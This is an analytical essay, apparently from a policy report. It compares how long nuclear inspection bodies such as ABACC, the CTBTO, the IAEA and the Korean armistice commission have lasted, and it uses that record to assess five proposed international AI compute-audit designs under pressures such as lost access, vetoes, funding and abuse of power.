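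Because its inspectors work part-time, ABACC can use experts it could never afford to employ all year. Part-time work also means each government learns about the other's plants from its own people. The danger is that inspectors will go easy on their neighbours and expect the same in return.

Argentina and Brazil share a nuclear inspection agency, ABACC. Under an agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA, in force since March 1994, the two agencies inspect together but draw their own conclusions. In 2024 the plants had 80 surveillance cameras, 47 of them owned by ABACC. ABACC also made 17 unannounced inspections and sent samples of nuclear material to laboratories in both countries. A government that wanted to hide something would have to deceive both its neighbour's engineers and the IAEA.

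ABACC gives Argentina and Brazil regular evidence that neither is building a bomb, which removes one of the main reasons for the other to build one. It also helps them resist demands for more intrusive inspections. In 2011, when neither country had accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to accept a regional system like ABACC as a substitute for the time being. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the cooperation partly to the two countries' shared hostility to the global non-proliferation rules and partly to a community of scientists who knew each other.

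ABACC completed its full inspection plan during the Covid-19 pandemic, which halted the New START inspections. Engineers carry out ABACC's inspections, and their work did not depend on good relations between the presidents of Brazil and Argentina. It continued when Presidents Bolsonaro and Fernández barely spoke, and again when Presidents Lula and Milei traded insults.

Brazil and the IAEA quarrelled over industrial secrets in 2004, when Brazil hid parts of its new enrichment plant at Resende from inspectors. Brazil said its centrifuges were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors might copy them, the Arms Control Association reported. That October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other parts covered, according to the association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Inspectors could still measure the uranium that entered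 and left, so they could check for diversion without learning how the centrifuges worked.

Because ABACC's money and inspectors come from its two members, either could stop it at any time. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of an organisation's death rises with the share of members that leave, and one departure from ABACC would remove half its membership.

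### Monitoring for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. At the end of 2023 it lacked nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which had just withdrawn its ratification. The CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty, has nevertheless been building and running the treaty's monitoring network since the late 1990s.

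The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network combines four methods. It is planned to have 170 stations that record vibrations in the ground, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, some of which also detect radioactive gases. The first three methods show where and when an explosion took place, and the fourth can show that it was nuclear. The stations send their data to Vienna, and every country that has signed the treaty can get the raw data and the analysis.

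The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, the first in 2006, when many stations were still missing. Because North Korea announced these tests, they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect one that a country tried to hide. Its designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and a much smaller test could escape notice.

Most members could not afford such a network on their own. A small country gets evidence that would otherwise come only from the great powers, plus training and equipment if it hosts a station. Tsunami warning centres also receive the data within minutes, and in 2011 the air samplers tracked radioactive material from Fukushima around the world. These benefits give governments a reason to keep paying while the treaty is stalled.

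The host country operates each station and can switch it off. In August 2019 an explosion killed several people at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea. Two days later, the two Russian air-sampling stations nearest the site stopped sending data, and others followed. Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary. Other stations had already recorded the vibrations and sound, so Russia could not hide the explosion, but outsiders lost some of the evidence about what had exploded.

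The CTBTO has lasted partly because its powers are limited. It cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the test-ban treaty takes effect, and it leaves members to judge whether a signal came from a bomb. It has therefore never had to demand entry to a Chinese or Russian test site, or ask its members to vote on doing so.

### The IAEA where nothing dramatic happens

The IAEA has inspected nuclear facilities since 1962, when its inspectors visited a small research reactor in Norway. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. This conclusion, its strongest, requires the wider access of the Additional Protocol. For most of the other states, it could confirm this only for declared material.

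Most governments accept IAEA inspections because they get something in return. Countries that sell reactors and uranium generally insist on the agency's safeguards, so a country that wants nuclear power has little choice. The agency also helps poorer members with cancer treatment, crop research and water supplies. Inspections also help a government that has no interest in the bomb to convince its neighbours of this.

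The IAEA has recovered from serious setbacks. In September 1982 the United States walked out of the agency's annual conference and suspended its participation after members rejected Israel's credentials. It returned within months, once the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 was worse, because it showed that the agency's inspection method was inadequate. Members responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, and about 140 countries have since brought an additional protocol into force.

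Soon after South Korea's protocol took effect in 2004, it led the government to disclose that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Before the protocol, South Korea had refused inspectors' requests to see laser facilities. The IAEA investigated, its board expressed serious concern, and South Korea cooperated. It was an ally of the United States with a large nuclear industry that depended on foreign trade, so it had far more to lose from a long dispute than from an embarrassing admission.

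### What is left of the Korean commission

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in additional troops or weapons. They could replace what wore out, but only through five ports of entry on each side. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that both sides complied. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

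The commission had twenty inspection teams, but it lost its main task within four years. The North brought in aircraft by other routes, and the commission often split evenly over whether to investigate because each side had chosen two of its members. In June 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South, complaining that the North was evading them, and the remaining teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone. A year later the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons.

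The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, set up to monitor the 1953 Korean armistice, still exists more than seventy years later. North Korea expelled the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, though Poland still takes part in some meetings from Warsaw. Sweden and Switzerland each keep about five officers at Panmunjom, on the southern side of the border. The officers observe South Korean and American military exercises and watch how the UN Command investigates alleged breaches of the armistice. They also leave reports in a letterbox for the North Korean army, which stopped collecting them in 1995.

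The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea gives the UN Command a neutral witness who can confirm that a military exercise was defensive. Sweden and Switzerland gain a diplomatic role in the region by posting a few officers there. Closing the commission would save almost nothing and would remove one of the last working parts of the armistice.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that an organisation with minimal activity can preserve legal authority, experience and contacts at low cost until governments need them again. If the two Koreas agreed on new limits, they would have a recognised body to build on. But it would need new inspectors and new rights of access, so it would mostly save legal and diplomatic work.

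### Which explanations fit?

The four bodies differ on most of the features that might explain their survival:

| | ABACC | CTBTO | IAEA | Korean commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 50 permanent staff** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Routine technical work** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at first |
| **Several independent sources of data** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but fewer where access is limited | No |
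| **Benefits for those it checks** | Large | Moderate | Large for most countries | Small, and only for the South |
| **Low political stakes** | Yes, today | Fairly, as it cannot yet inspect | Yes, in most countries | No |
| **Needs votes to renew its mandate** | No | No | No | No |

An inspection body can last without a large staff. ABACC has 23 permanent employees, and the Korean commission has even fewer on site. A large staff is also not enough to keep a body going, since the OSCE had hundreds of monitors in Ukraine when Russia blocked their mandate. Debre and Dijkstra's finding that larger staffs help organisations survive may hold where staff can look for new tasks, but an inspectorate has only one task and needs its host's permission to do it.

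Routine technical work helps an inspection body last by making its visits unremarkable. ABACC's survival through years of bad relations between the presidents of Brazil and Argentina is good evidence for this. But New START inspections were just as routine, and they never restarted after the pandemic.

Independent data protect an inspection body's findings more than they protect the body itself. Russia gained less by silencing its air samplers in 2019 because other kinds of stations had already recorded the explosion. A government that can hide only part of the evidence has less reason to accept the political consequences of obstruction. Satellites did not save New START, though, because they could not count the warheads on a missile.

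Benefit to the inspected party distinguishes the bodies that worked from those that failed better than any other factor on the list. If their joint inspections ended, Argentina and Brazil would each lose a source of reassurance and an argument against stricter inspections. Most IAEA members would have trouble buying nuclear fuel without inspections. Iraq's only possible gain was an end to sanctions, which it might never get, and Russia gained nothing from investigators who blamed its Syrian ally. Benefits can also change, as they did for Russia under New START once it was at war in Ukraine.

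Low stakes could also explain why the three working bodies have lasted, and they are harder to arrange. Negotiators can give members fuel, data or technical help, but they can't make a country care less about a weapon. The CTBTO kept the stakes low by postponing its most intrusive power, which would be a poor model for a body that needs to enter sites from the first day.

None of the four bodies needs its members to renew its mandate. The Korean armistice has no end date, ABACC's founding agreement runs indefinitely, and the IAEA and the CTBTO continue unless their members decide otherwise. This probably explains why the Korean commission still exists, since North Korea has wanted to be rid of it for decades but has never had a renewal to block. A permanent mandate does not explain why the other three still collect useful evidence, because that requires access, which depends on what the host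 gains by granting it.

### Do they last because nobody wants to cheat?

Some inspection bodies may have lasted because they inspected countries with nothing to hide, which is easy work. Suppose that half of all inspection bodies watch a country that wants to cheat, and that these have a 20 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, while the rest have an 80 per cent chance. Four-fifths of the survivors will then have watched countries that did not want to cheat. Anyone who studied only the survivors might credit their cameras or voting rules for a success that came from their members' good intentions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the general point that features common among long-lived organisations may have been just as common among those that did not last.

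Gray's 2018 article cites a related argument, that governments tend to join organisations that ask them to do what they would have done anyway. The IAEA's history gives this some support. The agency used to allocate inspection effort according to how much nuclear material a country had, so as late as the 1980s more than half of that effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, though few people thought any of them was building a bomb.

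Historians disagree about how close Argentina and Brazil came to a nuclear competition before they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes two rivals that averted one. They had quarrelled over a dam, Argentina had revealed that it could enrich uranium, and the press had found deep shafts at a Brazilian military site. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney then chose to trust each other. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. If that is right, ABACC confirmed a peace that already existed, and we can learn much less from it about how to inspect a determined opponent.

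The two accounts are closer than they look. Even if neither government was racing the other in the 1980s, each had the technology to start later, and a military government that could not see what its neighbour was doing might have been tempted to. Regular inspections make fear of a neighbour's programme less likely to develop. They can therefore be part of the reason a government does not want to cheat, but we cannot tell from ABACC alone how large a part, because nobody knows what the two countries would have done without it.

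The IAEA offers a better test, because some of its members did want to cheat. Its board has found six countries in breach of their safeguards obligations. The agency's own inspections first exposed the problem only in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 did not match the plutonium the country had declared. The other cases came to light through a war (Iraq), a change of government (Romania), a voluntary confession (Libya), an opposition group (Iran) and an air strike (Syria).

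Nuclear inspections have a poor record of discovering cheating but a better record of deterring it. Most of the known cheats worked at undeclared sites, which was slower and more expensive than taking material from an inspected plant. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel, hoping to finish a bomb before anyone could stop it. The bombing of January 1991 ended the attempt. Inspections had made taking this material risky for years, but they could not have stopped a government that no longer cared about being caught.

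ABACC now faces a harder task because Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Inspectors cannot follow the fuel to sea, and Brazil has military reasons to hide the reactor's design. Since 2022 Brazil has been consulting the IAEA and ABACC on special procedures that would protect the design while letting the IAEA confirm that nobody diverts the fuel. Brazil says that the submarine will carry only conventional weapons and that its low-enriched fuel poses no proliferation risk. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expects the project to make ABACC more important, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. Argentina will have to decide how much of the programme it needs to see.

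## Would the audit bodies proposed for AI survive these pressures?

None of the five designs compared here addresses every pressure that stopped or weakened earlier inspection bodies. Only one, by Scher and colleagues, has a full treaty text, with fifteen articles and notes. The other four come from a magazine article, a research centre's blog post, a guest commentary and an academic paper. These focus more on what inspectors could detect than on who would appoint the director. Such gaps are normal in pieces of this kind, but negotiators would have to fill them before any of these bodies could open.

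### The five designs

The draft by Scher and colleagues creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general. The council acts only by consensus. It adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once. The technical body keeps the chip registers, which each country must update every 90 days, and coordinates continuous checks at every data centre with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Before anyone can start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing. Countries outside the council must obey the rules but have no vote. They can suggest amendments, which take effect for everybody once the council agrees.

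*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a more modest bargain between Washington and Beijing. Each side would declare its large training runs in advance, so that neither is surprised, but there would be no upper limit on training. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access when the two did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, from extra inspections to the loss of market access. Daley offers this as a test case for thinking about verification, not as a plan to implement.

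Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at the Alva Myrdal Centre, want a multilateral organisation built like the OPCW, with a monitoring network inspired by the CTBTO's. The network would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that data centres supply voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others after an anomaly or a member's request.

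Whole-lab inspection, proposed in AI Frontiers, would need no new organisation. American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. They could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search this material for violations. Because they would be watching the research itself, they could enforce rules that can't be expressed as a FLOP count, such as a ban on AI systems designing their successors.

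Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell large quantities only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The agency would begin by comparing company documents with what the companies do, then add remote checks, and only later send inspectors into data centres. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is the more likely outcome.

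| | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who inspects | Who decides | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | The council, by consensus | Council members | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The United States and China, each with a veto | Any party, on 12 months' notice and without its chip clusters |
| **Daley** | Not stated | Not stated | A joint secretariat | Both governments; voting rule not stated | Not stated |
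| **Andersson Sundén and colleagues** | Not stated | Not stated | The organisation's own staff | Not stated | Not stated |
| **AI Frontiers** | No common head | Not stated | Each government's inspectors, in the other's companies | Each government for itself | No rule, but either could revoke access |
| **Belfield** | Not stated | Not stated | The agency | The agency judges compliance; chip-making states withhold chips | Not stated, but outsiders lose chip imports |

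### How they compare under seven pressures

| | Scher and colleagues | Daley | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | AI Frontiers | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost access** | Unverifiable chips must be off; others may use force | Consequences agreed in advance | Remote data as a fallback; penalty not stated | Export controls, sabotage of suppliers | No more chip imports |
| **Expiry** | No end date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
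| **Veto** | Either council member can block almost anything | Not stated | Automatic triggers need no vote; the rest not stated | Nothing to vote on, but each host can end access | Not stated |
| **Fear of spying** | Lighter checks at sensitive sites, but both governments get all the findings | Reports kept separate from other secrets | Neutral staff; access rules not stated | Accepts that secrets will leak | Remote checks that hide the content |
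| **Money and staff** | Dues from council members; pay not stated | Not stated | Names the pay gap and the tenure limit; remedy not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Dated rules** | Director can act for 30 days, then either member can veto | Short rounds of joint testing; procedure not stated | Continuous revision; procedure not stated | Inspectors watch the research itself | Standards grow in stages; procedure not stated |
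| **Leniency** | Inspectors from both rivals, but an accused council member can block a challenge inspection | Breaches defined in advance | Automatic triggers | Inspectors work for the rival | Not stated |

Funding is the most neglected subject in these proposals. Only Scher and colleagues say who would pay, and their rule would leave the body with two contributors at the start. If the United States and China split the bill evenly, a refusal by either would remove half the body's income. By comparison, the CTBTO has to manage without a little over a fifth of its income when the United States pays late.

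The designs differ most in how they handle secrets. Daley would filter out everything except evidence of compliance, while AI Frontiers would open nearly everything. The draft combines both approaches. Military and intelligence data centres can have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks, and inspectors may not take storage devices away from a training site. But the technical body must give everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An Indian or French company that opened its training code to the technical body would have to assume that both governments could learn what was in it.

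The two designs that send rivals to inspect each other are the least likely to suffer from the leniency found in Gujarat, since a Chinese inspector in California gains nothing by pleasing the company. These inspectors may instead exaggerate what they find, because a government may want to accuse its rival for other reasons. For the director-general in the draft, the risk is leniency. Either council member can block a recall, but both must agree to a reappointment, so a director who wants a second term has a reason to avoid offending either government as the fourth year approaches.

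### A dispute in year four

Suppose the draft has been in force for nearly four years and the director-general's first term is about to end. One of the two council members, Country A, refuses to reappoint the director-general or accept anyone else. In the same week, it bars inspectors from two data centres that each have 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, the two centres together could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP every three and a half hours.

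Country B would know about the closure within hours, though not what the chips were doing. The draft requires continuous checks, so someone would be refused entry or a signal would stop, and the technical body would have to report it.

Elsewhere the inspectors could carry on, because their right of access comes from the agreement and does not depend on the director. But the draft names no deputy and does not let a director stay until a successor arrives. The director's powers over the technical rules would lapse when the appointment ended, and the thresholds would start to go out of date. A could also refuse to approve the next budget.

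If B complained formally, A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, in which time the two data centres could complete 34 forbidden runs. B could then ask for a challenge inspection, but both the inspection and a council finding that A has broken the rules would require A's agreement.

One article of the draft seems helpful because it requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body cannot tell what the chips are doing. However, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not say whether a judgment that checks have failed counts as a decision. A would certainly argue that it does. Even if A accepted the duty to switch off its chips, B would have to use satellites and power lines to confirm that they were off.

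After five days of letters, the draft offers almost no response that is both collective and peaceful. Acting alone, B can impose sanctions, ban visas, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. As a last resort, if there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The council reviews each action afterwards, but it could not condemn B's actions without B's vote.

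The dispute could also stop research that the agreement allows. Every medium-sized run needs both an American and a Chinese signature, so A and B could each retaliate by withholding theirs, and laboratories in third countries would have to wait until the dispute ended. The draft therefore stops these runs by default when its members disagree, but it has no equally firm default for when a data centre's owner refuses entry.

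Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not give voting rules for the organisation they propose, so suppose that it copies the OPCW's. The OPCW's council recommends a director-general by a two-thirds vote and the conference of all members appoints one, so A could not keep the post empty on its own. The budget would pass in the same way. A great power can still use such a vote to remove a director. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss their first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

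This organisation might take longer to notice the closure. If the two data centres had been sending readings, their stopping would trigger an automatic request for a visit, and every member would hear of the refusal within a day or two. But the readings are voluntary, and if A had never supplied them, electricity data would show that the data centres were busy but not that inspectors had been shut out. The members would find out at the next routine visit, which could come after 200 forbidden runs if visits were monthly.

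The organisation would keep its director, budget and network, and would continue to visit other sites, perhaps including others in A's territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open what the members should do about A. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, but a great power could tolerate the same penalty.

An alarm would therefore come sooner under the draft, but the multilateral organisation would be harder to paralyse. Some of the draft's weaknesses would be easy to fix. The director could stay in office for up to a year while the council looked for a successor, and the duty to switch chips off could apply automatically a few hours after inspectors lost access. Deciding who is at fault in a council of two is a much harder problem. If the accused government cannot vote, the accuser decides alone, and neither government would accept that. The council would need more members,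 or a neutral panel that decides only this question.

### Can monitored chips replace political consent?

If chips could report on their own use, an agreement might depend less on whether a government kept letting inspectors in. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how far this approach could go. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. Even so, it concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though they cannot do so today.

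The method requires new monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. All of this depends on the inspected government's cooperation. Satellites can show another country's buildings and power lines, but only that country can give reliable evidence about what its chips are computing.

Whole-lab inspection could start sooner, but it gives up most of the secrecy that Harack and colleagues try to preserve. The five years of research would produce a form of inspection that more governments might accept.

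Daley doubts that better instruments settle the matter. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate, not on a scientist's calculation. American opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and people disagreed about how much weight to give it. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

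The same argument would arise over AI. A critic can always describe a smaller hidden cluster or a cleverer way to split up a run. Daley expects a cycle in which governments that fear spying restrict the data they hand over, the missing data leave more doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the fear of spying worse. Daley suggests that before negotiating, both countries test monitoring methods together and publish the remaining uncertainty, so that opponents have to argue against measured error rates.

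Some technical measures require a government's consent only once, when they are set up, and the government cannot easily change its mind later. Scher and colleagues mention several that they left out of the main draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. New chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries. Or the parties could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

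The draft allows remote switches but puts them under the Executive Council, where Country A would have to vote to disable its own chips. A licence that expires unless both countries renew it avoids this problem. If licences were daily, a closed data centre of the size in the example could finish about three forbidden runs before its chips stopped, compared with two dozen if they were weekly.

Governments have strong reasons to refuse chips that stop working when a licence lapses. A rival could let the licences lapse during a trade war, and a hacker who stole the keys could shut down hospitals and banks along with the laboratories. The locks also have to withstand an owner who has expelled the inspectors and can work on the chips undisturbed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure monitoring hardware, but it assumes a state that cheats covertly and fears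 being caught, so it does not cover open defiance. Monitored chips could make consent last longer and harder to withdraw, but two governments would have to trust the chips enough to install them.

### Does withholding chips give lasting leverage?

Belfield relies on a different kind of pressure. A government that expelled inspectors would lose its supply of AI chips and gradually fall behind. A country can stockpile uranium for decades, but AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them. Chip supply is also more concentrated. Each kind of equipment controlled by the main nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries.

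The nuclear record supports this for most countries, since few suppliers sell reactor fuel without inspections. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that could similarly have to accept inspections to buy chips. They might resent having to ask for a powerful technology that the agreement lets other countries hold. But they would have a continuing reason to let inspectors in, as countries did with the inspection bodies that stayed useful longest.

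This leverage depends on the race continuing, because old chips are a handicap only to somebody who wants to train the largest models, which a strict cap forbids. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents can buy no more, and a tenth of the chips fail each year. After five years, about 59,000 remain, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 12 hours instead of 7. An embargo would therefore be a serious threat under an agreement that let the industry grow, but a weak one under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. They would require a departing country to surrender its chips, but enforcing that would again depend on force.

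Smuggling also weakens the threat. In 2024 Belfield reported that most assessments found chip diversion to be small and unimportant. A year later Scher and colleagues estimated that between 100,000 and a million H100s had already been smuggled into China. Even 100,000 would fill the data centre in the example.

China is also trying to reduce its need for foreign chips. Belfield thought a complete domestic supply chain was years if not decades away. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan said that China's policymakers and its AI industry as a whole concentrate more on making models efficient. American export controls began in October 2022. Three years later, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused, China's leading company would need only about six months to catch up. This suggests that a large country can still be close behind after several years without free access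 to the best chips. It does not prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them.

The threat is even less effective against the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in the supply chain and could in theory cut off supplies to the United States if it expelled inspectors. But Belfield notes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, so they would be very unlikely to do so. If the agency could punish importers but not the leading AI power, China would see it as little different from the present export controls.

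The United States also uses chip sales to bargain over other matters, as it did when it tightened its controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chips can reward inspection only if a country that passes can count on getting them. Otherwise, it could admit inspectors and still lose its supply in a dispute over tariffs. The exporting states could promise to restrict sales to a compliant country only for reasons listed in the agreement, though an American president might be unwilling to accept that limit.

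### Would a lasting body have too much power?

Making an audit body hard to stop is dangerous if the body can abuse its position. IAEA inspectors can measure and report but cannot close a reactor, whereas the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues could refuse or pause a training run. It could also approve or forbid each transfer of AI chips, order countries to gather their chips in fewer places, and keep the list of methods that developers may use. One of its divisions would decide which research to prohibit, and the parties could not then fund, teach or publish it. It could also track where AI researchers work and have American and Chinese officials interview them.

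Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse these powers for authoritarian ends, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. The proposed agreement would prevent that and give governments time to build proper institutions. Scher and colleagues also suggest keeping each power narrow, sharing control between several countries and being open about how officials use the powers.

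How persuasive this reply is depends on what the reader expects to happen without an agreement. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near will accept a good deal of surveillance to avoid it. But someone who thinks it is decades away, or that several competing companies would share the technology, would have to accept real controls now to prevent a danger that may not arrive. The reply also doesn't resolve a practical problem with the draft, which lets governments complain about each other but gives no appeal to a company whose training run inspectors refuse or a researcher whose subject becomes illegal. Both would have to persuade their own government to take up the case.

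Each fix that makes the technical body last longer, such as income that governments cannot withhold or a director who stays on after the term ends, also makes the body harder to control. The vetoes that would let Country A paralyse it are also the main check on its director.

The conflict is smaller if the body's powers to observe are separate from its powers to command. Access to sites, sealed records, core staff and the publication of basic facts could continue unless a large majority voted to stop them. Orders that restrict people, such as a new research ban or the refusal of a whole class of training runs, could lapse after a fixed time unless the members renewed them, as the director's emergency changes to the thresholds already do. An independent panel could hear appeals within days. Observers cannot stop a dangerous run, but a technical body could not stop one by force either, and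 in the scenario Country B was always going to decide what to do.

A more serious risk is that the two leading members, the United States and China, use the body together against other countries. Having both on the council only prevents each from using it against the other. The technical body can authorise exceptions for work it considers safe, including runs above the strict limit, and only the United States and China could veto them. They could approve exceptions for their own companies and refuse them to Indian or European ones. Giving other countries seats on the council would reduce this danger but would add more vetoes under the present rules. A simpler precaution is to publish every exception, along with the size of the run, the reason for the exception and the country that requested it.
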